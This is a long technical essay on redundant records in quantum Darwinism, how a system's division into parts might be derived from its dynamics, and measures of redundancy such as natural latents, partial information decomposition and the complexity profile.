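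Most divisions of a large system give almost no redundancy. Dividing a fixed state at random has the same effect as fixing the division and picking a random state. Brandão, Piani and Horodecki (2013), in *Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism*, note that after a random interaction, a fragment with less than half of the environment holds almost no information about the system. For one system qubit and 20 environment qubits, a fragment of five typically shares about a thousandth of a bit with the system, while a fragment of fifteen shares nearly 2 bits. Two separate fragments can't both contain more than half of the environment, so at most one of them can hold much information about the system.

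### Fragments in models of real environments

Even when physicists agree on the basic pieces of an environment, such as individual photons or atoms, they still have to group them, because a single piece often holds a poor record of the system. Suppose the system is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each of 1,000 environment qubits ends up in one of two states with an overlap of 0.9 (0 means perfectly distinguishable and 1 means identical). One qubit then shares 0.29 bits with the system, but a fragment of ten shares 0.91 bits. If observers can miss a tenth of the information, the environment holds 100 separate records. If they can miss only a hundredth, each record needs 21 qubits, and there are 47 records.

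Which qubits go into each fragment doesn't matter in this example, because every environment qubit starts in the same state and interacts with the system in the same way. All fragments of the same size therefore share the same amount of information with the system. Zwolak and colleagues study symmetric environments of this kind. The redundancy does depend on how noisy the qubits are at the start. If each has an initial entropy of h bits, the redundancy shrinks in proportion to 1 − h as h approaches 1, and an environment that starts completely random (h = 1) holds no records of the system.

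In other environments, a record can be read only from certain pieces taken together. *Classical branches and entanglement structure in the wavefunction of cosmological fluctuations* (2017) describes a state with redundant records on neighbouring pairs of particles but not on any single particle. For an example with qubits, suppose every pair is in the state |00⟩ + |11⟩ if the system is 0 and in the state |00⟩ − |11⟩ if it is 1 (leaving out a constant factor). Each qubit alone gives 0 or 1 at random in both cases, but a joint measurement of any pair reveals the system's value. Two qubits from different pairs reveal nothing about it, so fragments of the same size can contain a full record or none, as with the classical slips of paper.

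Pleasance and Garraway (2017), in *An application of quantum Darwinism to a structured environment*, compare two ways of building fragments in one model. A qubit holds a single quantum of energy, which it can pass to many groups of oscillators. A fragment consists of whole groups in one scheme, and in the other it contains only the part of each group that can hold the energy for a while and pass it back to the qubit. These parts, which Pleasance and Garraway describe as the environment's memory, lose energy to the rest of the environment, from which it never returns.

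When each piece is a whole group, the plot develops a plateau over time, unless the qubit and its environment keep exchanging energy strongly. When each piece is only a group's memory, a similar plateau appears if the memory leaks slowly. If the memory leaks quickly, it loses the information, and the curve soon drops below the level needed to define Rδ. So in this model, an observer's access to redundant information depends on which part of each group the fragment includes.

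Pleasance and Garraway also found that a plateau can overstate how much an observer can learn from a fragment. Quantum mutual information includes correlations, known as quantum discord, that nobody can extract by measuring the fragment alone. The extractable information rose steadily with fragment size under both schemes, without a plateau, so an observer would have to measure most of the environment to learn nearly everything about the qubit. The qubit has only one quantum of energy to pass on, so it can't leave a copy of its information in every group. Rδ can therefore be large even though few observers could read the records it counts.

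### Does the theory assume the redundancy it explains?

Fields (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism requires an extra-theoretical assumption of encoding redundancy*, argues that quantum Darwinism is circular. Suppose two observers with separate instruments both see a pointer at 5. They might have two records of one system, or records of two unrelated systems that both happen to give 5, as could happen if an unseen technician were calibrating one of the instruments. The observers could rule this out by tracing the wires back to the source, but at the quantum scale this would eventually disturb the system and destroy the redundancy. Fields concludes that they have to assume their readings are copies.

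This argument sets a high standard for observers. Two people who read the same temperature on two thermometers in a room also infer, without proof, that the thermometers are measuring the same air. Copies can exist even if no one can prove they are copies, and a long series of matching readings makes coincidence unlikely. But quantum Darwinism is supposed to explain how observers who initially know nothing about a system can reach agreement about it, so it is fair to ask what they must already share.

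Fields also points out that nothing in quantum mechanics determines where a system ends and its environment begins. In *Classical system boundaries cannot be determined within quantum Darwinism*, also from 2010, Fields argues that observers need more than the boundary between the two state spaces to calculate which facts the environment will record. If they know only that the system is a particular set of gold atoms and the environment is the visible light around them, they can't calculate what the light will record, because a solid block of gold scatters light differently from a gas of gold atoms. In practice, physicists supply the missing information in classical terms. One standard calculation describes a dust particle by its mass, its electrical properties and the position of its centre. Fields adds that observers who each keep to one fragment have, in effect, already agreed on how to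 divide the environment.

Zurek acknowledges in *Quantum Darwinism and Envariance* that his arguments "depend on the ability to split the Universe as a whole into subsystems". In *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, Zurek (2022) lists the existence of composite systems as postulate zero, ahead of the usual postulates. He argues that a universe without subsystems would have no measuring devices, so nobody could ask why measurements have definite results. This explains why the theory needs some division, but it gives no reason to prefer the original five qubits to the five in which the copying is undone.

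### Theorems that hold for any division

The choice of fragments matters less in one respect. *Environment as a Witness* proves that if at least two separate fragments each hold a copy of two different facts about the system, a single measurement of the system can reveal both facts. The fragments therefore can't all hold copies of incompatible facts, such as whether the system is 0 or 1 and whether it is plus or minus. Like the uniqueness theorem for natural latents, this result compares two answers for the same set of parts.

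Brandão and colleagues prove a more general theorem, which applies to any interaction and any division into sufficiently many fragments. Imagine that someone measures the system and then prepares each fragment in a state that depends only on the result. For nearly all fragments, an observer with access to just one could hardly distinguish the real process from this imaginary one. The imaginary measurement is also the same for all of these fragments, so they can hold information about only one kind of fact. If d is the dimension of the system's state space, n is the number of fragments and r is the fraction of fragments that the theorem may leave out, the error is at most

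(27 ln 2 × d⁶ × log2 d / (n r³))^(1/3)

An error of 0 means that the two processes are indistinguishable. For a single qubit, d is 2, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 for 99% of fragments takes about 10¹⁵ fragments. The same guarantee for a system with ten dimensions takes about 50,000 times as many. Better proofs might lower these numbers, but any bound must depend on the size of the system. This is because each qubit in a system of n qubits could pass intact into its own fragment, and every fragment would then hold different quantum information.

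The theorem doesn't guarantee that the fragments contain any information. After a random interaction, small fragments reveal almost nothing, and the theorem still holds because a fragment's state need not depend on the result of the imaginary measurement. Brandão and colleagues therefore distinguish between the objectivity of observables, meaning that all fragments can hold information only about the same kind of fact, and the objectivity of outcomes, meaning that many observers can learn that fact and agree on it. They prove that observers will agree if each fragment holds nearly full information, but whether it does depends on the interaction.

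Qi and Ranard (2020), in *Emergent classicality in general multipartite states and channels*, prove a similar result that leaves out one region of the environment instead of a fraction of the fragments. They call this region the quantum Markov blanket, and its size doesn't grow with the environment. Any information that local observers can get outside it is approximately classical. In the second row of the table, the first environment qubit serves as this region, since it holds all the quantum information. *Maximal gap between local and global distinguishability of bipartite quantum states* (2021) tightens the bound in this result, so that it applies with fewer observers.

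These theorems take the division as given, but a different division can change which kind of fact observers can agree on. Suppose we store one qubit in a 100-by-100 grid of qubits using the Shor code, a method for protecting quantum information from errors. Any single row is then enough to learn whether the stored qubit was 0 or 1, and any single column is enough to learn whether it was plus or minus. So 100 observers can agree on a result for 0 or 1 if the fragments are rows, or for plus or minus if the fragments are columns.

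The grid resembles the slips of paper that recorded two coin flips, where grouping by person and grouping by coin gave different redundant information. But the coins had definite results under both groupings, whereas the grid's two groupings give redundant records of incompatible facts, so no single account of the qubit can treat both as settled. Having many records is not enough to settle a fact, since both of these facts have 100.

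### Records in separate places

Riedel uses the Shor code to show that redundancy alone doesn't select a unique set of classical facts, and then uses locality to rule out such cases. The approach only requires dividing space into small sites, not separating a system from its environment. A record can occupy any region made up of these sites, and records of different facts can occupy different, even overlapping, regions.

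The main theorem concerns how these regions overlap. It assumes that, for any two facts, no two records of one together touch every record of the other. All the facts are then compatible, and together they divide the quantum state into branches in which every fact has a definite value. The grid breaks this condition because every row crosses every column, so even a single row touches all the records of plus or minus.

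Ordinary objects seem to meet the condition easily. A chair's position has millions of records in light spread across a room, and two of those records are very unlikely to touch every record of some other fact. Riedel gets a rule that applies to each fact separately by choosing a length and accepting only facts with at least three records. Each record must be no larger than roughly that length and at least that far from the others. One record is then too small to touch two records of another fact, so two records can't touch all three. Two records per fact would not be enough, because a pair of qubits can hold two records of 0 or 1 and also two records of plus or minus.

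This rule can break the tie in the grid, which redundancy alone can't do. If the 100 qubits of each row sit close together and the rows are far apart, the rows count as records and the columns don't, because each column stretches across the whole system. If we rearranged the qubits so that each column sat close together and the columns were far apart, plus or minus would become the objective fact, even though the quantum state of the qubits would be the same.

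The rule also needs a length, and Riedel can't derive one. All the records of one fact can fit inside a single record of an incompatible fact, so two lengths can give different answers. Riedel half-seriously suggests 20 centimetres, because this would cover facts that several human brains could record. *Emergence of outcomes in quantum mechanics* (2019) says that locality in space seems fundamental to the method, and that it is unclear whether anyone can remove the length. The theorem also assumes perfect records, and Riedel hasn't shown that the branches stay the same when records contain small errors.

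### Records of the past

Strasberg keeps the given division of the environment but considers what the fragments reveal about the system's past, whereas work on quantum Darwinism usually considers its present state. Most records are about the past. A fossil carries information about an animal that no longer exists, and light from a distant object shows it as it was when the light left. Strasberg defines past redundancy as the information that many separate fragments now hold about an earlier event.

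In the five-qubit example, suppose that an interaction with something else resets the system to a fixed state after the copying. The environment qubits then share no information with the system's present state, so there is no redundancy in quantum Darwinism's sense. But each of them still reveals whether the system was 0 or 1 before the reset.

Strasberg finds the same pattern in a simulation of a real experimental setup, in which atoms pass one at a time through a cavity that traps microwaves. The cavity starts in a superposition of zero and two photons, and 800 atoms pass during its typical lifetime. Each fragment is a group of eight consecutive atoms. As the photons leak away, the atoms' information about the cavity's present state falls to zero, but their information about the initial number of photons remains.

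Perfect quantum Darwinism requires finely tuned interactions. If the system and environment consist of qubits, essentially only one form of interaction works. It also conflicts with the tendency of most systems to reach thermal equilibrium and lose information about their earlier states. Past redundancy survives that loss, so it can occur in a wider range of systems.

Strasberg's definition doesn't count every set of matching records as redundant. Suppose a system qubit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each environment qubit has a 1% chance of recording the wrong value, but they are always all wrong at the same time. Each then gives 0.92 bits about the system, and reading more of them adds nothing. The definition excludes these records because larger fragments never approach the full bit. If the errors were independent, a few qubits would be enough to identify the value almost with certainty.

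The definition still depends on a division of the environment. Strasberg takes the tensor product structure as naturally given, for instance by locality, and sets aside whether one could derive it from the dynamics. This structure leaves considerable freedom, because different past events can have records in different fragments, and someone has to specify which measurement to make on each fragment. But the definition doesn't need a fixed system, so it can cover events involving things that have since disappeared.

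Strasberg also argues that redundancy isn't enough for objectivity, because observers can't make every measurement that a fragment allows. Scattered light is the standard example of quantum Darwinism, but the main calculations concern spheres much smaller than the wavelength of visible light, in superpositions of positions that are also much less than a wavelength apart. The photons record the sphere's position in shifts in the phase of the light (the timing of its waves) that are too small for the human eye to detect. A larger object, at least about as wide as a hair, also affects the pattern of brightness and colour that reaches the eye. Dividing the light into photons gives many redundant records in both cases, but people can read them by looking only when the object is larger.

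## Can the dynamics alone determine what the parts are?

Work on redundancy usually starts by taking particles, places or qubits as the parts. This choice would be unnecessary if the system's law of motion determined the parts. However, Fields (2012), in *Consistent quantum mechanics admits no mereotopology*, quotes a 1998 remark by Zurek that "it is far from clear how one can define systems" from the state space of everything and its law of motion.

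In quantum physics the law is the Hamiltonian, an operator that determines how a state changes over time. The system's possible energies make up the Hamiltonian's spectrum. Carroll and Singh pose a small version of the problem in *Quantum Mereology* (2020), whose title refers to the study of parts and wholes. They ask whether there is a procedure for splitting a system into two qubits, given its four-dimensional state space and its Hamiltonian.

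A system can be divided into parts in many ways. By a formula in Stoica (2026), *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, it takes 9 numbers to specify one division into two qubits and over a million to specify one into ten. The Hamiltonian does little to narrow the choice, because without labelled parts it is only a large matrix, and a change of basis can alter its entries but not its spectrum.

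### Divisions with simple interactions

In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) look for a division in which each interaction involves only a few parts. A Hamiltonian is k-local if each of its terms involves at most k parts. For example, a Hamiltonian in which particles interact only in pairs is 2-local.

Most Hamiltonians have no division into parts that makes them local. A 2-local Hamiltonian on ten qubits has 436 adjustable coefficients, but ten qubits have 1,024 energies, so almost no list of 1,024 energies belongs to a 2-local Hamiltonian. The remaining question is whether a list that belongs to one 2-local Hamiltonian can also belong to a different one.

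Some Hamiltonians are 2-local under more than one division into parts. The standard example is a quantum version of the chain of magnets from an earlier section, with a sideways field acting on each magnet. If we replace the magnets with variables that record whether neighbours match, the field and the interaction between neighbours swap roles, apart from some extra terms at the ends, and the Hamiltonian is still 2-local. Cotler and colleagues call two such divisions dual. Duality matters for redundancy because the same kind of replacement in the classical chain of 1,000 magnets reduces the total correlation from 713 bits to 0.

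Cotler and colleagues argue that duals are rare. They treat two divisions as equivalent if the Hamiltonian looks the same in both after re-encoding single parts, renumbering the parts or transposing the matrix. They prove that if a class of local Hamiltonians contains one suitable example with no duals, almost all Hamiltonians in that class have none. The proof first uses a polynomial in the Hamiltonian's coefficients that is zero whenever the Hamiltonian has duals arbitrarily close to it. A polynomial is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere, so one example where it isn't zero shows that almost all Hamiltonians in the class have no duals arbitrarily close to them. A second theorem covers duals that are further away.

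The result therefore depends on finding examples, and Cotler and colleagues found them numerically. They used a random 2-local Hamiltonian on ten qubits to show that almost all such Hamiltonians have at most finitely many duals. For six-qubit chains with the same interaction between every pair of neighbours, they ran 1,000 searches from random starting points, and all returned the original Hamiltonian or an equivalent one. This is good evidence for small systems, but for larger ones they could only conjecture that examples exist.

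A 2-local division also need not resemble ordinary space. *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio, 2025) points out that Newtonian gravity is 2-local although it acts at any distance. The paper also cites a finding that most Hamiltonians have a division in which they are approximately 2-local. Allowing approximate 2-locality therefore makes suitable divisions common, but the uniqueness theorem covers only exact 2-locality.

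### Divisions into subsystems that keep to themselves

Carroll and Singh look for subsystems that behave almost classically. Identifying pointer states, Zurek's term for the states that survive contact with the environment, normally requires a boundary between system and environment. Carroll and Singh instead use the behaviour of these states to find the boundary.

One procedure follows pointer states over time for each candidate division and tracks two rates. The first is how quickly the system becomes entangled with its environment, so that describing each part separately no longer describes the whole. The second is how quickly the system spreads out instead of staying near one classical path. The best division minimizes a combination of the two. A planet does well on both counts, whereas an arbitrary mixture of the planet's atoms and distant starlight would do badly. The procedure works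 in principle, but the number of coordinates to search grows exponentially with the number of parts.

Paolo Zanardi, Daniel Lidar and Seth Lloyd took a different approach in 2004, starting from the operations that an experimenter can carry out. Suppose the available observables fall into several groups, and observables in different groups commute, so measuring one doesn't disturb the others. Suppose also that no two groups share a non-trivial observable, and that together the groups generate every observable of the system. Then, as Soulas and colleagues explain, exactly one tensor product structure matches the groups. This result is exact, but the observables are given in advance, and the law of motion plays no part in choosing them.

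*Operational Quantum Mereology and Minimal Scrambling* (2024), by Zanardi and three co-authors, uses a system's dynamics to choose how to divide it. Scrambling is the spread of information from one subsystem across the whole. The paper选择s the division in which scrambling starts most slowly, so that each subsystem keeps its own information for as long as possible. In important cases, this is the division with the weakest interaction between subsystems.

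More than one division may satisfy criteria of this kind. In *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) fix one Hamiltonian and search for all the divisions whose subsystems behave almost classically, allowing that there may be several.

### Why the Hamiltonian isn't enough

Cristi Stoica argued in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021) that no rule using only the Hamiltonian can single out one physically meaningful division. A transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged can turn one division into another. The Hamiltonian has exactly the same form in both, so such a rule cannot select one over the other.

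The rule is not unique, because some transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian change the division. For ten qubits, the transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian have at least 1,024 free parameters, while those that preserve the division have only 31.

Time evolution is one transformation that preserves the Hamiltonian. In the previous section's five-qubit example, the original qubits held four records, and running the copying backwards gave new qubits that held none. If a constant Hamiltonian does the copying, it has the same form in both sets of qubits, so it can't determine whether the state contains four records or none.

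This doesn't contradict the theorem of Cotler and colleagues, because they count the two sets of qubits as equivalent. Soulas and colleagues trace much of the confusion to later authors who took the theorem to select a single division. Some physicists, for example, hope to derive space by treating the parts as places and using the mutual information between them to measure distance. But equivalent divisions can give different mutual information for the same state, and therefore different geometries.

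### Adding the state

Soulas and colleagues then prove that the Hamiltonian and the current state together can determine a division. They assume that the energies are all different and that the current state has a component at each one. Every other state can then be produced by applying the Hamiltonian repeatedly to the current state and combining the results, so each state can be identified by its relation to the Hamiltonian and the current state.

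Next, Soulas and colleagues list how entangled each part should be at every address. At most one division fits this list, because the list determines which states have no entanglement, and those states determine the division. They offer this as a proof of principle and acknowledge that the list has a less obvious physical meaning than locality does.

Stoica replies that one can write such a list for any division, so the choice of list determines the division. He compares this to claiming to derive the electron's mass after entering it by hand. This objection is hard to answer because the list effectively describes the desired division in another notation. A more convincing rule would exclude some divisions, as the requirement of 2-locality does.

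Stoica's other objection is that the current state and the state an hour ago are related to the Hamiltonian in exactly the same way. A fixed rule that derives the parts from the Hamiltonian and the current state would therefore give parts that change along with the state, so the entanglement between them would never change. In the five-qubit example, if there were no records at the start, none would ever form.

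To avoid this, one could apply the rule at a single chosen moment and keep the resulting parts, or change the list over time to compensate. Stoica considers both roundabout ways of specifying the division directly. A defender might answer that the divisions obtained at different moments all have the same records forming in the same order, and differ only in which moment counts as the present. That would preserve the history, but the rule still wouldn't determine how many records exist now.

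By March 2026 the two sides agreed on much of the mathematics, including that the Hamiltonian alone can't select one division in the strict sense. Soulas and colleagues think that uniqueness up to equivalence is the right standard in physics, provided that the state is among the things compared. Stoica thinks that the programme can recover at most the form of the law, meaning which parts interact and how, but not the state of the world. In *Causality from the spectrum* (July 2026), Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues extended the programme from subsystems to causal order, meaning which events can influence which.

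### The classical version

Classical physics has a similar ambiguity. Cotler and colleagues note that the same equations can equally well describe four particles on a line that interact only on contact or two particles in a plane that interact at a distance. Physicists normally resolve this by taking the particles' positions as given.

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore separate the choice of observables from what the dynamics can determine. They start with the observables that someone can measure, then group together all detailed states that give the same measurements. They split any group whose states lead to different observations later, and continue until each group predicts its own future as well as possible. The result is the coarsest description that includes the observations and predicts its own future.

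A dial has six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and advances one position at each tick. Someone who can see only whether the position is even or odd needs two groups of positions to predict what they will see, because even always leads to odd and odd to even. Someone who can see only whether the dial is at 0 needs to distinguish all six positions, because each is a different number of ticks away from 0. Someone who can see only whether the position is a multiple of 3 needs three groups: 0 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 5.

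The law is the same each time, but the description it produces depends on the observables. Likewise, pressure and temperature are enough to describe a gas for someone with a pressure gauge and a thermometer, but someone who could track every molecule would need a far more detailed description.

These descriptions group a system's states and don't directly divide it into parts. But the dial's two-group and three-group descriptions together determine its position, so they can serve as two parts. They are the only two-valued and three-valued parts that don't influence each other, so the law determines the parts here once someone has specified their sizes and required them not to interact. If all six positions are equally likely, however, the two parts share no information, so nothing is redundant.

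### What someone still has to supply

Each proposal adds something to the law of motion before it selects anything.

| Proposal | Supplied in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotler and colleagues | Number and size of the parts, and how many may interact at once | Usually no division. If there is one, it is almost always unique up to equivalence, assuming that a suitable example exists |
| Carroll and Singh | A preference for little entanglement and little spreading | A way to rank divisions, with no guarantee of a single winner |
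| Zanardi and co-authors, 2004 | The available observables | Exactly one division |
| Zanardi and co-authors, 2024 | A preference for slow scrambling | The division or divisions that scramble most slowly |
| Soulas and colleagues | Number and size of the parts, the state, and a list of entanglement values | Exactly one division, if any fits the list |
| Shalizi and Moore | The observables | Exactly one coarsest self-predicting description |

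The two results that select exactly one division require the most input. The others require less, but Stoica's argument applies to any rule that uses only the Hamiltonian, so at best they select a family of divisions related by the Hamiltonian's symmetries.

### Does the selected division contain redundant information?

None of these proposals includes redundancy in its criterion, and nobody seems to have shown that information is redundant in the division a rule selects. A small model shows that whether it is redundant can depend on the rule.

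Suppose one system qubit interacts with four environment qubits, and the Hamiltonian is

H = g(Z0Z1 + Z0Z2 + Z0Z3 + Z0Z4)

Here g is the strength of the interaction, and each Z is an observable that equals +1 if its qubit is 0 and −1 if it is 1. Z0 belongs to the system. Each environment qubit starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, then rotates one way if the system is 0 and the other way if it is 1. At the right moment, each environment qubit's two possible states are perfectly distinguishable, so the environment holds four perfect records of the system.

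Now replace each environment qubit with a new one that records whether the old one matches the system. Its observable is Z′1 = Z0Z1 for the first qubit, and similarly for the others. The Hamiltonian becomes

H = g(Z′1 + Z′2 + Z′3 + Z′4)

No term involves more than one of the new qubits, so they never interact. The starting state has no entanglement in either division, and none develops in the new one. The same law and the same state therefore produce four perfect records in one division and none in the other.

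A rule based only on the weakest interaction or the least entanglement would choose the division without records. Such rules generally carry this risk, because parts that never interact can't make records of each other. Both divisions satisfy the 2-locality rule, so they are dual, and this Hamiltonian is one of the rare exceptions to uniqueness. These exceptions matter because the interactions Strasberg describes as necessary for perfect quantum Darwinism are also rare, so a theorem about almost all Hamiltonians need not apply to them.

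The outcome changes if the system can also flip between 0 and 1 on its own. In the original division, a flip involves only the system. In the new division, a flip changes whether the system matches each of the four old environment qubits, so the term for it in the Hamiltonian involves all five new qubits. The 2-locality rule now excludes the new division and keeps the original one, in which the environment can still record the system if the flips are slow compared with the copying. But when the flips are slow, the five-qubit interaction is weak, so a rule that minimises the strength of interactions would still favour the new division over the original, even though the environment contains no records in the new division.

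## Can redundancy be defined without committing to one partition?

Strong redundancy is too strict a test for a dog, since no single atom reveals the species, and weak redundancy is too lenient, since one could remove far more than one atom and still recognise the animal. Wentworth has suggested an intermediate condition, that an observer should be able to recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. This condition doesn't require grouping the atoms. He hoped that any latent meeting it would also approximately satisfy some form of mediation, with an error that shrinks as the required sample gets smaller.

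Random samples work better than cubes for uneven bodies. A cube might contain only stomach water, but a random 2% of the atoms is spread over the whole dog and so shows its outline.

### Codes that hide information from small samples

Wentworth also found a counterexample to his own proposal. One can encode information so that every sample above a certain size reveals it and every smaller sample reveals nothing. The method uses exclusive-or (⊕), where p ⊕ s equals p if s is 0 and the opposite of p if s is 1.

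A small version has three parts and a secret bit s. Someone flips three fair coins, p, q and r, and fills in the parts as follows.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| X1 | p and q |
| X2 | p ⊕ s and r |
| X3 | q ⊕ s and r ⊕ s |

Each part on its own looks like two fair coin flips, whatever the value of s. Any two parts together reveal s, because one contains a flip and the other contains the same flip XORed with s. For example, someone with X1 and X2 can recover s by comparing p with p ⊕ s.

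Knowing s doesn't make the parts independent. Each part has 2 bits of entropy and the whole system has 4, so the total correlation is 6 − 4 = 2 bits. Once s is known, the whole system has 3 bits of entropy left while each part still has 2, so the total correlation rises to 6 − 3 = 3 bits. A larger latent doesn't help much either. Any two parts determine all four of the original bits, so the largest latent that every pair determines is the complete state rather than a summary of it.

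With more parts, this method soon becomes impractical. Letting any 20 of 1,000 parts reveal the secret would mean encoding it separately for every group of 20, so each part would have to hold about 7 × 10³⁹ bits. Wentworth noticed that the parts in such a code must be enormous and suggested that a reasonable limit on their size might make the idea workable.

Other codes use much smaller parts, however. A method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 needs only about 10 bits per part in the same case. It hides the secret in a polynomial with 20 coefficients, using arithmetic modulo the prime number 1009. The secret is the polynomial's value at 0, and the 1,000 parts hold its values at 1 through 1,000. Any 20 values determine the polynomial, while any 19 leave every possible secret equally likely.

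Wentworth's condition only has to hold for most samples, so parts that each hold a single bit can meet it. Suppose someone flips ten fair coins, and each of 1,000 parts records whether the number of heads in a random subset of them is odd. A random sample of 20 parts reveals all ten flips about 99.9% of the time. A random sample of five reveals the first flip at most about 3% of the time, and otherwise gives no information about it. The first flip therefore passes the 2% test, but knowing it leaves almost all of the 990 bits of total correlation in place.

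A better remedy might be to require evidence to build up gradually, as it does in a gas, where each molecule provides a little information about the temperature. But this could exclude things that people have concepts for. One commenter imagines a precisely built nanomachine with an appendage that can be in the same position whether the machine is travelling or gathering resources. It might be possible to tell which it is doing only from how several of its parts are arranged together.

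Sampling also depends on the choice of what to sample. The proposal avoids grouping the atoms only by treating each atom as a separate part with an equal chance of selection.

### Redundancy over a chosen family of subsets

Daniel C, who has worked on natural latents, proposes a more flexible definition. It starts with a chosen family of subsets of the parts, which can overlap, unlike the groups in a partition. A latent is redundant over that family if every subset in it determines the latent, at least approximately. If the family contains each single part, this is strong redundancy, and if it contains every set that leaves out one part, it is weak redundancy.

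The four slips from earlier show how this works. Slips 1 and 3 record coin a, and slips 2 and 4 record coin b.

| Latent | Smallest sets of slips that reveal it |
|---|---|
| a | 1; 3 |
| b | 2; 4 |
| (a, b) | 1 and 2; 1 and 4; 2 and 3; 3 and 4 |

This list includes the grouping by person, because slips 1 and 2 belong to one person and slips 3 and 4 to the other, but that grouping has no special status.

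Daniel C prefers latents that many small subsets reveal, but the number of subsets and their size can conflict as criteria. Either of two slips reveals coin a, whereas revealing the pair (a, b) takes two slips, which can be chosen in four ways. The mediation condition could help narrow the choice, because the four slips are independent given (a, b), while a alone leaves 1 bit of dependence between the records of b. Daniel C thinks combining the two criteria with mediation would probably pick out the latents that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, but hasn't worked out the details.

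The number of possible families grows very quickly with the number of parts. One can ignore any subset that contains a smaller subset in the same family, because if the latent can be determined from the smaller subset, it can also be determined from the larger one. This still leaves 4 families for two parts, 18 for three, 166 for four and more than 7.8 million for six.

Sometimes the family of subsets follows from the situation, and otherwise someone has to choose it. For example, if several agents receive different but overlapping observations, each agent's observations can form one subset. A latent that is redundant over this family is one that each agent can work out from its own observations.

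### Dividing information into non-overlapping pieces

These families form a structure called the redundancy lattice. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), a review of the field, explains that families higher in the lattice provide at least as much redundant information as those below them. For two parts, the family at the bottom contains each part separately, and the one at the top contains only the two parts taken together.

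Williams and Beer introduced the lattice in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) as part of a method called partial information decomposition. The method divides the information that several sources provide about a target into pieces, with one piece for each family. With two sources S1 and S2 and a target T, there are four pieces:

I(S1, S2; T) = redundant + unique to S1 + unique to S2 + synergistic

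The redundant piece and the piece unique to S1 must add up to I(S1; T), and likewise for S2. This gives three equations for four unknowns, so one of the pieces needs its own definition. Researchers usually define redundancy and calculate the rest from it.

Researchers disagree about the definition even in simple cases. Suppose the sources are two independent coin flips and the target is the pair of results. Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, because each source provides 1 bit about the target. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) recounts the objection that this treats equal amounts of information as the same information, even though each source reveals a different coin. Critics therefore proposed the identity property, which requires the redundancy in this case to be zero.

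A newer measure, based on shared knowledge, gives a third answer. If both coins land heads, for instance, someone who has seen either one knows that they didn't both land tails. This rules out one of the four possible outcomes, which provides log2(4/3), or about 0.42, bits of information.

Strong redundancy is zero here, because only a constant can be read from both coins. But using it in the decomposition can make other terms negative. Suppose the sources are the coin and its faulty record from earlier, and the target is the coin itself. Strong redundancy is also zero in this case, so the coin provides 1 bit of unique information and the record provides 0.531 bits. Together they provide only 1 bit about the target, so the synergy has to be −0.531 bits. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) describes another case, in which no measure can meet several plausible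 requirements at once. Strong redundancy is again 0 bits there, but the redundancy would have to be at least 0.123 bits to keep the synergy from being negative.

*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with three sources, no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity property while keeping every piece non-negative. The standard counterexample uses two coin flips and a note of whether they match as the sources, and all three together as the target. One can learn the first flip either from its own record or from the other two records combined, so it counts as a 1-bit piece of redundant information. The same is true of the second flip and of the note. These three pieces add up to 3 bits, but the system contains only 2.

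Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, give a formula for two sources that meets all the requirements they list. They also prove that no decomposition based on the lattice is consistent for every subset of more than three sources. In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), they argue that the lattice itself causes the problem. Two systems can have identical pieces but contain different amounts of information about the target, so no rule can recover the total from the pieces.

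In one such pair of systems, each system consists of three slips of paper. In the first system, the slips record two coin flips and whether they match. In the second, there are three independent flips, and each slip records one of them directly. The other two slips jointly encode that flip, with one holding a random bit and the other holding that random bit ⊕ the flip. In both systems, each of three bits can be learned from one slip or from the other two combined, so the pieces are identical. Yet the three bits contain 2 bits of information in the first system and 3 in the second, because any two of them determine the third only in the first system.

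Lyu and colleagues can correct the count when the target consists of all three sources. They measure redundancy among the three using the largest latent that is strongly redundant without error. They then leave out one of the three pieces that link a single source to the other two, which reduces the total for the flips and the note to 2 bits. This correction requires knowing how the pieces are related, information that isn't in the lattice.

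These results weaken Daniel C's proposal less than they weaken the decomposition, because one can still list which subsets reveal a particular latent without assigning an amount of information to every family. But one can't assume that latents belonging to different families are separate pieces of the system's information that can each be counted once and added up. Ruthenis, who uses a similar decomposition, expects the problem to be minor in worlds that divide cleanly into levels of abstraction.

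### Counting how many parts share each bit

The complexity profile only counts how many parts share information, without listing families. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam developed it, later with Benjamin Allen and Blake Stacey. Its value C(k) is the amount of information that at least k parts share. C(1) is the entropy of the whole system, and the values from C(2) upwards add up to the total correlation.

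| System | C(1) | C(2) | C(3) | C(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three flawless records of one flip | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Four slips recording two flips twice each | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same slips grouped by person | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| The same slips grouped by coin | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Two flips and a note of whether they match | 2 | 2 | −1 | – |

Unlike strong redundancy, the profile of the four separate slips shows that two parts share each bit, although no bit is in all four. But it doesn't show which slips share which coin. The profile would be the same if slips 1 and 2 recorded a, instead of 1 and 3.

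For the two flips and the note, C(3) is negative, so it can't be the size of any variable the three parts share. The counting works as if information were area in a diagram of overlapping circles, and this system doesn't fit such a diagram. The profile replaces a single measure of redundancy with one for every scale, but it still depends on the parts, since regrouping the slips changes it.

### Searching over partitions

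Another approach is to try every partition and keep those that yield a good latent. Four variables have 15 partitions, ten have 115,975, and the 24 noisy instruments from earlier have about 4 × 10¹⁷, so a search would need shortcuts. It would also need a way to score the results.

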